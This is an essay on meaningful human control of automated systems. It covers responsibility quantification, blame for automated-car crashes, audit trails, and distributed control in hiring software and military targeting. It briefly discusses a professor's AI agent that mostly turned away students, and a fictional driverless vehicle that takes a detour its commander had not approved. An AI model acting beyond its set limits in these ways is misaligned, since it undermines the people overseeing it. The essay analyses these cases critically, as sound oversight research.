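The recruiter's four hours give her 72 seconds for each applicant who passed, or 14.4 seconds each if she checks all 1,000. If a recording lasts ten minutes, she can hear about an eighth of it in 72 seconds, while 14.4 seconds is enough for little more than opening the file and reading the name.

In 72 seconds per result, the reviewer can notice an empty recording or an applicant whom the software scored for the wrong job, so it would be fair to hold her responsible for catching these errors. But she can't judge in that time whether the software underrated someone's teamwork, so signing all 200 results would imply that she had checked more than she could have.

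She could also use the four hours to check a random sample of the 800 rejections. At the five minutes per application that the employer's requirements specified, she could review 48, or just under 5% of all applications. If the software had wrongly rejected 40 people, her sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that she recognises a wrongful rejection when she sees one, and she couldn't tell from a single mistake how many others there are. But finding one would give her grounds to stop the round, if she has the authority to do that.

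So with four hours, the recruiter could be responsible for raising the alarm, but not for 1,000 individual decisions. Someone else has to be responsible for the remaining decisions, most plausibly the manager who set the four hours. The manager had the ability to do this arithmetic and the authority to change the time budget. The recruiter still bears some responsibility, because she could have told the manager that the time was too short.

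More time isn't always enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that an employer would have no control over a hiring system that delivered its assessments only after the selection had finished. They also warn that a manager who has the final say but only approves the software's recommendations may lose the ability to judge applicants, much as drivers lose skills they no longer practise. A person can therefore have enough ability when the system is introduced and too little a year later, even if the rules stay the same.

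### Influence as a share of uncertainty

The rule involves comparing responsibility with ability and authority, but it has no unit for any of them. Flemisch and colleagues draw all three as bars and markers on a scale from fully manual to fully automated control. They admit that before an accident, people usually describe responsibility in words and rarely as an exact number.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a number for one part of the problem, causal responsibility, which is how far a person's actions shape the outcome. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is always the same has an entropy of 0. For an outcome Z with probabilities p(z), the entropy is

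H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

For a system that classifies cases and leaves the final decision to a person, the human share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where Y is the machine's output and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. If the machine's output settles the outcome, the share is 0. If the outcome is independent of the machine's output, the share is 1.

Suppose the employer now lets the recruiter reverse rejections as well as passes, and she reverses 2% of each at random. She turns 4 of the 200 passes into rejections and 16 of the 800 rejections into passes, so 212 people go through to the next round. The two entropies are

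H(Z) = −0.212 log₂ 0.212 − 0.788 log₂ 0.788 ≈ 0.745

H(Z|Y) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.141

and her share is 0.141 / 0.745, or about 0.19. She changed 2% of the results and gets a score of 19%, so nobody should read the score as a percentage of decisions.

The same calculation gives scores for other ways of doing her job.

| What the recruiter does | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms every result without opening a file | 0 |
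| Reads every file carefully and finds nothing to correct | 0 |
| Reverses every result | 0 |
| Reverses 2% of passes and 2% of rejections at random | 0.19 |
| Reverses the same numbers, but only results that were wrong | 0.19 |
| Judges every file carefully without seeing the software's results, and agrees with 90% of its passes and 90% of its rejections | 0.57 |
| Tosses a coin for every applicant | 1 |

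The person who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, because the software's output gives no information about how the coin will land. The careful independent judge scores lower because she and the software often reach the same result, even though neither influenced the other. Correcting 20 real mistakes counts as much as making 20 new ones. The score measures influence, and a decision can have a lot of influence without any good reason behind it, whereas tracking requires that results change for the right reasons.

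Douer and Meyer could reply that they claim only that meaningful human control requires *some* causal responsibility, which the coin tosser has, and not that this is sufficient. But even this weaker claim is doubtful. The recruiter in the second row of the table reads every file and would have corrected any mistake, so she has real control over the results, yet she scores 0 because there were no mistakes. The formula depends on what she did in the cases that came up, but her control also depends on what she would have done in others.

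The original model also leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. In some configurations it gives the same score to a weapon that fires only if an operator approves and to one that fires unless the operator objects. The two weapons would probably differ a lot for an operator who has ten seconds or is looking the other way. Similarly, the recruiter's four hours affect the calculation only by affecting what she does.

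### Better machines and worse judges

The measure is more useful for predicting when a human role becomes nominal. Douer and Meyer modelled a rational person who knows how good the machine is, has independent information about each case, and agrees with its designers on how bad each kind of error is. Her share falls as the machine gets better at telling the two kinds of case apart. It drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good at this as she is. Above three times, her share is close to 0, and giving her the final say changes very little.

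A person's share of responsibility rises when she and the machine weigh errors differently. With a machine three times as good as the person, her share was under 10% when the two weighed errors similarly, and between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for acting differed by more than a factor of ten. This makes sense for hiring, where a recruiter has good reason to overrule accurate software if it is set to treat a wrongly rejected applicant as a minor loss and she considers the rejection a serious wrong.

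In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective ones were longer on average. A red or green signal showed a classification system's judgement of each item. For half the students, the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped heavily, so their own judgement was poor. Every student worked with both an accurate system, which was right 87% of the time, and a weaker one, which was right 69% of the time. (The paper's expanded formula subtracts the wrong entropy in the numerator. The correct numerator, given in the earlier paper, is H(X,Y) − H(Y), where X is the person's decision.)

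In three of the four combinations, the students' measured share was within 13 percentage points of the optimum. In the fourth, students with poor judgement used the accurate system and had a share of 46% when 12% would have been best. They told defective items from intact ones less well than the system did alone, and would have done better by copying its signal. The first inequality predicts this when authority exceeds ability. A designer who tries to raise the human share may therefore make the results worse.

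The task was far simpler than judging an applicant, though, and the students had only length to consider. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an early demonstration of the measure, was also limited to simple automation and one type of failure.

### Reasonable decisions that end badly

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. Its chief executive resigned, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. Many warnings are false, and an average over many decisions can't show whether one decision was defensible.

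They therefore add a measure of how reasonable an action was, given what the person knew at the time. It compares the expected value U of the action she chose with that of the best available action:

reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

The best action scores 1, and much worse actions score close to 0. In the worked example, 20% of cases are real problems and a system issues a warning. Given the warning alone, the chance of a real problem is 72%. The person's own observation is strong evidence against a problem, and properly combining it with the warning lowers the chance to 8%. Under the assumed payoffs, acting on the warning has an expected value of −8.4, and ignoring it has an expected value of 7.6. If the person ignores the warning and the problem turns out to be real, the decision still scores 1, because a reasonable person would also have ignored it and been wrong 8% of the time.

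This is an improvement because it separates bad judgement from bad luck, but it still doesn't account for why she acted. Someone who picks the best action by tossing a coin also scores 1 for that decision, although a long series of decisions would show that they were guessing.

The score also depends on the payoffs someone sets and the units they use. In the example, the two options differ by 16 points, so acting on the warning scores almost 0. If the units were a hundred times larger, the same difference would be 0.16 and the score would be 0.85. An investigator could make an indefensible decision look quite defensible just by changing the units.

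If the software's score is the only useful information the recruiter can take in during her 72 seconds, it is reasonable for her to confirm it. Her reasonableness is then 1 and her influence is 0, meaning she did nothing wrong but did not make the decision. An employer that blames her as the nominal supervisor is avoiding responsibility for how it designed her job.

### Who people blame after a crash

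Ordinary people may not follow the rule when they assign blame. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment that tested this with 250 licensed drivers, 12 of whom were excluded for failing attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a partly automated car drives well for a long time, suddenly asks the driver to take over, and crashes when she fails to. The driver is paying attention in one story and distracted in the other four. Her distraction is either brief or longer, and she either chooses it (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or lets her mind wander to dinner or her holidays.

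Participants used 100-point scales to rate how aware the driver was, how able she was to deal with the situation, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were. Based on the fitted model's coefficients, they rated the attentive driver at about 81 for awareness and 75 for ability, and a distracted driver at about 34 and 41.

But the driver's reduced ability had no detectable effect on blame. For each point of lost ability, the driver's responsibility fell by an estimated 0.07 points (99% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.23). A driver whom participants considered 30 points less able would therefore receive about 2 points less blame, or about 7 at the upper end of the interval. The manufacturer's estimated responsibility was about 56 points below the driver's, and the car's was about 65 below. Participants did not shift blame to either when the driver was less able. Distracted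 drivers received somewhat more blame than the attentive one, and it made no detectable difference whether the distraction was deliberate.

Beckers and colleagues conclude that the public's judgements conflict with the balance that Flemisch and colleagues proposed, and that blaming the driver may be unreasonable, since people are bad at supervising automation for long periods. They illustrate the mismatch by plotting responsibility against ability, with a diagonal line above which responsibility exceeds ability. The line is only a rough guide, as they acknowledge, because there is no basis for equating 40 points of ability with 40 points of responsibility.

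Participants could also defend their answers. In every story where the driver's ability was low, distraction was the cause, so participants may have blamed her for letting herself become distracted rather than for reacting too slowly. The tracing condition treats the drunk driver in the same way. Many participants argued that the driver accepted the duty to supervise when she used such a car. This defence is stronger when a podcast distracted the driver than when her mind wandered, because people can't simply decide to keep their minds from wandering.

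A better controlled test would keep the driver attentive and vary only the warning time, for example one second versus ten. If participants blamed both drivers equally, they would clearly be ignoring ability. Earlier work had not isolated ability either. One experiment in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), with 973 participants, varied whether a human, a machine or both were in charge of the car, and whether they intervened wrongly or failed to intervene.

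The participants were also mostly young, with a median age of 25, and 201 of the 250 recruits rarely or never drove partly automated cars. Nobody told them how badly people supervise automation. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether that information, or more experience with such cars, would change their judgements.

In the later simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, drivers answered separate questions about whether they had sufficient control and whether they felt responsible. Separate questions are useful because a driver can feel fully responsible for a car she can hardly influence, and a single question about control would miss that.

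Distraction also appears to be common in real crashes. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers January 2015 to August 2025 and lists distracted driving as a factor in 28.7% of crashes with such vehicles, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. The figures don't show that automation caused the distraction, and journalists may look harder for distraction when a car was partly driving itself. Still, a manufacturer should be able to foresee that some drivers will be distracted. It has the ability and authority to design a car that monitors the driver's attention or warns her earlier, so under the rule it could carry more of the responsibility than the participants gave it.

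## Linking system actions to accountable people

When a rejected applicant complains, an employer may not know whose decisions led to the rejection, even if it has matched each person's responsibility to their ability and authority. To address this, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a fourth property: two-way links between what the AI does and the people responsible for it.

The forward link starts with a person, who should be aware of their responsibility when making a decision with moral implications, even if software carries it out later. For example, the manager who sets a pass mark should realise he is rejecting people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think design can help, for instance when the car that pulls over at an accident also reminds its driver of her duty.

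The backward link runs the other way, so that people can readily identify the human decisions behind an outcome.

### Why the links demand more than tracing

The original tracing condition requires only one person with the proper technical and moral understanding. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want everyone who makes a morally significant decision about design, deployment or use to demonstrate that understanding. For the hiring system, one well-informed manager might satisfy the original condition, but the stricter version would also cover whoever chose the training data, bought the software or confirmed the list.

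In their view, tracing also fails if nobody can reconstruct the decisions afterwards, even if everyone decided responsibly and with full awareness. This standard is too strict for the recruiter with her spreadsheet, but reasonable for a system that a vendor and several departments built together.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose Amina applies for a call-centre job and is automatically rejected because she scored 58 and the pass mark is 60. Eight months later, she learns that a friend with similar experience got the job, and she asks who decided to reject her.

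| Decision | What the firm finds | Does the link hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the list | The recruiter's name and the time she clicked "confirm" | Partly. She confirmed the 200 passes and never saw Amina's file |
| Setting the pass mark | The mark came with a template from an earlier vacancy, and the manager who chose it has left | No. Nobody chose 60 for this job |
| Choosing the model | The log lists the vendor's "version 4" | No. The vendor has since changed the model and kept the name |
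| Choosing the training data | The operations department picked 300 staff interviews | No. It kept no record of who picked them or why |
| Deploying the software | The finance director signed the purchase order | Partly. He approved the price, and nobody recorded approving the use |

The link between the inherited pass mark and an accountable person is the easiest to repair. The manager who opened this vacancy could have changed the mark, so he is probably responsible for keeping it. But the software never prompted him to decide, so the forward link was missing too. The employer could make every pass mark expire when its vacancy closes and block scoring until a named person enters a new one. That person would then have to knowingly choose to keep the old mark.

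The firm can't repair the operations department's link after the fact. Interviews with staff might recover some of the reasons for their decisions, but people tend to remember their decisions as more considered than they were.

### What a working record contains

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a similar investigation at an imaginary bank. A customer followed a chatbot's mortgage advice and later learned that the product didn't suit her. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with which instructions and settings, and who approved it. In many firms, this information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

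The proposed solution is a single chronological record of technical events and human decisions. Each entry for a decision lists its owner, reason, scope and limits, and links to supporting documents. An entry for Amina's vacancy could state that the hiring manager set the mark at 60 on 3 March, for this vacancy only, after seeing which past applicants it would have rejected. People also record exceptions to the usual rules, which an investigator will often want to see first.

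Each entry contains a digest of the one before it. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. Altering or deleting an earlier entry therefore breaks the chain, which makes the tampering detectable. However, the chain can't be used to detect a decision that nobody entered, such as the operations department's choice of interviews.

The record also has to tie each result to the exact configuration that produced it. Azarang's *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that firms use to release software or run AI models. It found none that by default records a digest covering everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, including the model, its instructions and its settings. Of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents, 16 record a numbered version by default, but the number can stay the same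 when what it refers to changes. On one platform, for example, a team can change which model answers without releasing a new version.

Approval records were also patchy. By default, 8 of the 27 AI platforms recorded who approved a release and when, compared with 13 of the 20 platforms for ordinary software releases. The survey is a preprint by a single independent researcher and covers what platforms document, not how firms use them. Firms can add their own records, but an employer that relies on its platform's defaults probably couldn't tell which model scored Amina.

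Her employer would also need the vendor's cooperation. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a vendor could publish signed references to its internal records, along with digests of its models, without disclosing the models. They built a small open-source program that records training, deployment and approvals in one log. The program shows that the technical part is feasible, but they did not test whether investigators reach the right answer with it.

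The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems such as hiring software to log events automatically from 2 December 2027, under an amendment reported by The National Law Review in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) gives the minimum period for keeping the logs as six months, which could run out before Amina complains.

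### Many hands and many things

Even complete records may not identify one responsible person, because many people contribute to a system (the "problem of many hands"). *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who located the problem at several levels of software development. No one in a company makes all the decisions, and separate groups build separate parts, often on top of other firms' software. She also observed that the decision behind a mishap often lies somewhere other than its most visible cause. In Amina's case, the recruiter is the most visible person but had the least influence.

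Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the "problem of many things", in which many technologies also interact. The hiring software might use one program to transcribe speech, another to score the transcript, and settings chosen by the employer.

Suppose a year earlier Amina would have scored 62 against a pass mark of 58. Since then, the vendor has replaced the transcription program and updated the scoring model, each of which lowered her score by 2 points, and the employer has raised the pass mark by 2. She now scores 58 and needs 60. She would still have passed if only one of these changes had been made, and undoing any one of them now would give her exactly the mark she needs. The three people responsible can each truthfully say that their change alone didn't cause her rejection, but not that it made no difference.

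A perfect backward link would lead to three decisions and three owners but would not determine how to divide the blame. The employer can avoid some of this difficulty by naming an owner for the combination, who must test the effect of any change to the whole on past applicants before approving it. That person would have seen Amina's margin disappear.

Linking actions to accountable people is harder when several AI agents share the work. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that human organisations have a chain of command, whereas a coordinating agent may have nominal authority over other agents without being able to see how they reached their results. The paper calls for records of how agents delegate work to each other. Such records would help to reconstruct events, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that some outcomes have no single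 point of failure because they emerge only when the agents interact.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend designing the organisation and the technology together. They mention Actor-Network Theory, a sociological approach that maps people and objects in one network. Its classic example is a door closer, which shuts the door gently so that people don't have to be considerate. The vacancy template similarly relieved the manager of choosing a pass mark. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept such delegation to technology but want people to do it deliberately.

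### Comparing the tools

A decision log is the most direct way to answer Amina's question, though it depends on people filling it in. Its main technical limit, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, is that it establishes the order of events but not what caused them. The log might show that the vendor updated the model two days before Amina applied, but not that the update is why she didn't get the job.

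Glass-box monitoring focuses on the system's behaviour instead. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes translating values into explicit limits on a system's inputs and outputs, and checking whether the system stays within them. This doesn't require seeing inside the model, so it suits software whose vendor won't disclose how it works. In the paper's mortgage example, one way to respect privacy is to let the system see only the information that customers already give the tax agency. One way to be fair is to bar the system from refusing a mortgage as unaffordable if the payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income.

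Some limits are much easier to monitor than others. The employer could require that a person review every rejection within two points of the pass mark. A program could check this for one applicant at a time, and it would have flagged Amina's file. A rule that similar applicants must get the same result is harder to monitor because 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs to compare, and somebody first has to decide what makes two applicants similar. Aler Tubella and colleagues note that this choice can introduce bias.

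A glass box can detect when a result breaks a rule, and if the team documented its reasoning, an investigator can trace the rule back to the value behind it. But the glass box can't identify who set the pass mark. If Amina's rejection broke no rules, the monitor would not flag it. Aler Tubella and colleagues also leave the method's formal language and technical implementation to future work.

Requirements traceability connects each part of a system to the requirement it fulfils and the tests that check it. Azarang quotes one technical definition of it as the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". The values hierarchy is a form of traceability that starts from moral values. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) extends the idea to cover why people created a system and which decisions they made in creating it, and identifies gaps between what this requires and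 the tools available. Traceability could help Amina's employer find out why the software has a pass mark at all, but not who set it to 60 for this vacancy.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) draws a matching distinction between records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, and records *about* a system, which describe how people commissioned, built and monitored it. Answering Amina's question requires both kinds of record and a shared version identifier to connect them.

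An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated purpose. The employer's main claim might be that it can name the people behind any rejection within two working days. Narrower claims, such as that every training set has a named owner, would support it, each with its own evidence. Writing the case would have exposed the missing record in the operations department before Amina applied. But the employer writes its own case, and the case covers the system in general, so it can't replace the records for a particular applicant. Software can check some of the logic, but Azarang cites the computer scientist John Rushby's view that the remaining doubts require human experience and insight.

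An employer that can adopt only one of these tools should probably start with the decision log, since Amina can't get an answer from the other three without it. Logging has drawbacks, however. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of staff resisting record-keeping required by accountability rules. A recruiter who knows that the log counts opened files may open every file without reading any of them. Ojewale and colleagues also warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, and advise recording as little personal content as possible.

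### Auditing the links

The backward link is fairly easy to test. An auditor can pick past outcomes at random, give the staff only the applicant's number, and time how long they take to find the decisions behind each outcome and the owners of those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues don't say how fast "readily" is, but the purpose of the trace can suggest a limit. If the firm fills vacancies within two weeks, a trace that takes three weeks can still prevent a repeat, but it comes too late to give the applicant another chance at the job.

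Suppose the auditor samples 60 rejections and the staff trace all of them in time. If 5% of rejections were untraceable, the chance of this result would be only about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the true rate is probably lower. But this assumes the cases are independent. All 800 rejections in one round share a pass mark, a model and a training set, so drawing the whole sample from that round would test those links only once. The auditor should spread the sample over many rounds, though a small firm may not have that many.

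Staff could also quickly trace a result to the wrong decision. To check for this, the auditor can have someone change a setting in a trial round, note who did it, and see whether staff identify that person. For real cases, the auditor can rerun the recording with the earlier pass mark, transcription program and scoring model to see which changes affected the result. This requires keeping the old versions and Amina's recording, and keeping the recording conflicts with the advice to keep little personal data.

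Audits also need a rule for cases they can't settle. Azarang examined 15 public software projects that had adopted tools for proving that a release matches what the developers built and tested. The published releases confirmed the match for five projects, fell short for two, and weren't enough to check the other eight. Azarang counted those eight as undetermined, which is fair to projects whose evidence may be elsewhere. An auditor inside the firm should count such cases as failures, because the backward link requires that people can find the answer.

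The forward link is harder to test because it concerns what someone was aware of at the time, which a signature doesn't prove. Records can sometimes disprove awareness, though. If the manager approved the pass mark at 10:00 and nobody calculated its effects until 14:00, he can't have considered those figures. Azarang proposes checking that approvals come after the evidence they rest on, but recognises that this doesn't test whether the review was genuine.

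A better test would be to ask the manager, before he sees the figures, how many past applicants the mark would have rejected and which groups it would have affected most. The accuracy of his answers would show how well he understood the mark's effects, but not whether he felt answerable for them.

To test that, the auditor could separately ask the five people behind the decisions in the table who would have to answer to Amina for each decision, then compare the 25 answers with the log. If the manager names the vendor for the pass mark and the vendor names the manager, neither accepts responsibility for it, whatever the log shows. The auditor should ask without warning, because people can rehearse the expected answers, and soon after the decisions, because a complaint like Amina's would make people aware of a responsibility they hadn't considered when they decided.

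## Dividing control across design, deployment and operation

The recruiter confirmed the list that left Amina out, but other people had already chosen the training data, the model and the pass mark. Several writers on military technology conclude from similar cases that human control need not come from the operator. They think an organisation can control a system through decisions that many people make at different times, most of them before anyone switches it on.

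### What an F-16 pilot decides

Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target, and the pilot receives its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation on which bombs to use. The pilot flies to within range and presses the release switch at the moment the computer suggests. The bombs then steer themselves by GPS. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or assess whether the attack is legal.

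This F-16 pilot comes close to just pressing a button when a computer indicates, which Article 36 said was not enough for meaningful human control, yet few people would call a manned F-16 an autonomous weapon. If control had to sit with the operator, some ordinary air warfare would already lack it. Ekelhof therefore thinks it is better to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions.

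Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, follows targeting decisions through NATO's six-phase process, drawing on interviews and conversations with over fifty practitioners. Before the process starts, the North Atlantic Council must decide that military intervention is needed, and it approves broad sets of targets. A joint force commander turns the political aims into military objectives. Staff then list particular targets and match a weapon or other means to each. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. In this process people select targets over several phases, often before anyone has thought about a weapon, whereas people in the debate on autonomous weapons usually treat target selection as something the weapon does.

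This description is convincing, but it doesn't show that the people involved have enough control between them. The F-16 example works partly because the planners approved one building at one location. If they had approved "armoured vehicles in this valley" and left the weapon to find them, just as many people would have taken part, but they would have decided much less. An earlier version of the argument, in Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), addresses some of this. It accepts weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, but only if people still decide when and how to use them under the conditions at the time, and planners can't make all of those decisions weeks ahead.

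Software is also taking over parts of the planning. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Israel uses AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of targets before a conflict, and that the United States uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to manage and even automate its targeting. Ekelhof expected that such tools could either strengthen human control, by giving people a better picture of the situation, or cause an unacceptable loss of it. A planner who has to approve a long list of targets that software proposed may be in much the same position as the recruiter with 72 seconds per applicant.

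### Ranking people by their distance from the system

Calvert applies the idea of distributed control to autonomous systems in general. The framework places the technology and its user at the centre, with a remote supervisor at the edge of their immediate circle. Designers, manufacturers and the people who train users are further out, and government, regulators and society are furthest away. Each group can influence those closer in. For example, a regulator can't brake a car but can require its maker to install a system that does.

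People far from the centre change the system by choice, for instance through a software update, a training course or a new law. Calvert calls this explicit distal updating. Near the centre, change comes from experience, as users and some software learn, which Calvert calls implicit proximal updating. Whether somebody decided on the change is a more important difference between the two than speed.

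Calvert presents learning near the centre as a way to improve control, but such learning can also weaken it. A recruiter may learn that nobody notices when she skips files, and software that learns from her approvals would then be learning from decisions about files she hadn't read. Since nobody chose these changes, somebody further out has to look for them.

Umbrello combines two levels of control over autonomous weapons. The organisational level is the planning process that Ekelhof describes, and the engineering level is tracking and tracing as requirements on the weapon's design. He treats these as two descriptions of control over the same weapon, so a weapon that selects targets without live supervision can still be under human control. Each level seems to depend on the other. A commander's restrictions are useless if the weapon can't follow them, and engineers can't design for restrictions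 that nobody has stated. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* makes a related point by calling the operator a latecomer, who can influence the weapon only in ways that its design allows.

Verdiesen and colleagues add the period after use. As Calvert summarises it, their framework is a nine-cell grid. The rows are the technology, the people working with it and the institutions that govern them, and the columns are before, during and after a weapon's deployment. For the Dutch armed forces, the cells would include the mission mandate, the rules of engagement and the after-action report. Verdiesen and colleagues treat accountability as a form of control, because a commander who reviews a mission can't undo it but can change the next one. The grid is useful mainly for finding empty cells. Amina's employer, for example, has nothing in the cell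 for institutions after use, because nobody reviews a hiring round once the jobs are filled.

### Writing the reasons down in advance

Live supervision is especially hard with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves. Baum and colleagues think live supervision can't be enough for such systems. In their example of the professor's correspondence agent that mostly turned away students, the professor gains little from the agent if she has to approve each of the dozens of messages it handles every hour, but if she instead reviews the totals at the end of the week, the students have already lost their meetings.

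Baum and colleagues use Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automation, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes and learns from the result. When monitoring becomes impractical, more of the work has to happen before and after the machine acts, which Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. The professor writes a "normative agenda" that contains the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. She regularly compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. She might add that the agent must ask her before it declines a second student in the same week. She still intervenes in some cases, which she has chosen in advance.

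The best argument for this approach is that more live supervision might not have helped the students. A professor checking the refusals one at a time could have approved them all, because the harm lay in the pattern of refusals. Somebody has to define a good pattern before anyone can check for it.

The approach also makes it fairly clear who is responsible for what. The professor is at fault if she leaves something important out of the agenda or doesn't properly inspect the results. The provider is responsible if the software can't represent the agenda or the agent doesn't follow it. If harm occurs even though everyone acted reasonably, the professor owes the people affected an explanation but doesn't deserve blame.

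For this to work, the software has to represent reasons along with their exceptions, keep records that the professor can read, and apply her revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues think that current agents don't seem to meet these conditions in any demanding sense, and that people should hold off deploying high-risk agents until they do. They also admit that agendas and inspection records could end up giving only the appearance of oversight. The bigger limitation for the hiring case is that their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out institutions and groups of people who share oversight, and Amina's employer is both.

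### Command in place of control

Military officers already delegate to people they can't supervise. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, known as the commander's intent, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this to machines and replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", a term they credit to Devitt (2023). They argue that in war an enemy can jam the link that live supervision depends on, and that a machine that waits for a person loses the speed it was used for.

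They illustrate the idea with a fictional mission in which a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. Slowing down on a dusty track adds 2–3%, so the vehicle carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives partway through the detour, and the soldier reaches surgery.

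Hepworth and colleagues think a good human subordinate would have acted this way, which is plausible. But the commander approved the detour too late to decide whether to take it, and the story would be much less reassuring if the detour had led into an ambush. The real problem is that the order didn't specify what to do if the link failed. A link failure was foreseeable, since unreliable links are one of Hepworth and colleagues' own reasons for preferring command. If the order had added "if you can't reach me, you may take up to 10% longer", the detour would have been within limits the commander had set.

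They also want to assign accountability through the military unit as a whole, instead of relying on an individual's ability to override the machine. This alone doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, though the unit's commander could be the person that condition requires.

Much of the disagreement with "control" is about what the word means. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as an operator's direct oversight of a system and ability to intervene. If it instead means tracking and tracing, then a vehicle that follows its commander's intent is responding to a distal reason and may well be under meaningful human control. Similarly, according to a text from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the earliest version of the concept didn't require physical control of the weapon.

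### Who decides what in the hiring system

The employer could divide control over the hiring software as follows. The roles and details are invented.

| Stage | Decision | Person | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | What the model scores | The vendor's product manager | Results of tests that change only the lighting, or only the content of an answer |
| Design | Which staff interviews to train it on | The head of operations | A dated record of the choice and the reasons for it |
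| Deployment | Which vacancies to use it for, and how much time the recruiter gets | The head of recruitment | A signed moral domain and a calculation of minutes per application |
| Deployment | The pass mark for this vacancy | The hiring manager | His estimate of whom the mark would reject, made before he saw the figures |
| Operation | Whether to reverse a result or stop the round | The recruiter | The share of planted errors she finds, and a rehearsal in which she stops a round |
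| After use | What to change after complaints | The head of recruitment | The date of each complaint, the resulting change and the repeated test |

The main advantage of distributing control is that the recruiter's job is now narrow enough for her to do well. She no longer has to make up for a badly chosen model in 72 seconds per applicant, because other people have to produce evidence about the model before she sees any files. Records also have to link the stages, so that people can trace a result back to each decision.

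### Does spreading control dilute it?

The main worry about dividing control is that nobody will have enough of it. Baum and colleagues reply that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when another person is responsible too, so the professor and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. This is a good answer to people who use the size of the group as an excuse. But holding more people responsible doesn't make any of them better able to prevent the harm; the recruiter, for example, still has the same four hours.

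Adding people can reduce control if they rely on one another to catch mistakes. Suppose one careful reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a badly set pass mark. If four people each had the same chance and checked independently, they would all miss it only about 6% of the time. But if each relied on the other three and had only a 10% chance of noticing, they would all miss it about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the single reviewer. Each of the four would need about a 16% chance to match her.

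The people in the table don't all check the same thing, so some faults may have only one person looking for them, or none. Suppose the software transcribes a regional accent badly. The vendor doesn't know how many applicants have that accent. The hiring manager sees only scores. The recruiter might hear the problem in a recording, but she can't change the software. All three could satisfy the rule that responsibility must not exceed authority or ability, and the fault would still go uncorrected.

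The employer can look for such gaps by listing the faults it can think of, then writing down who would notice each one, who could correct it, and whether they could do so in time to help the applicants. If one person would notice a fault and another would have to correct it, they need a reliable way to communicate. If nobody would notice a fault, control over it is diluted, even if every row of the table names someone. The list will miss faults that nobody imagined, which is one reason to review the results after each round.

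Article 36's demand for human control over each individual attack is one way to keep that control from being diluted across stages. Under such a requirement, planners couldn't defend an attack that nobody considered by pointing to the process as a whole. A hiring firm could similarly require a person to consider each rejection, but it would have to pay for that person's time.

### An owner of the whole and a route back to design

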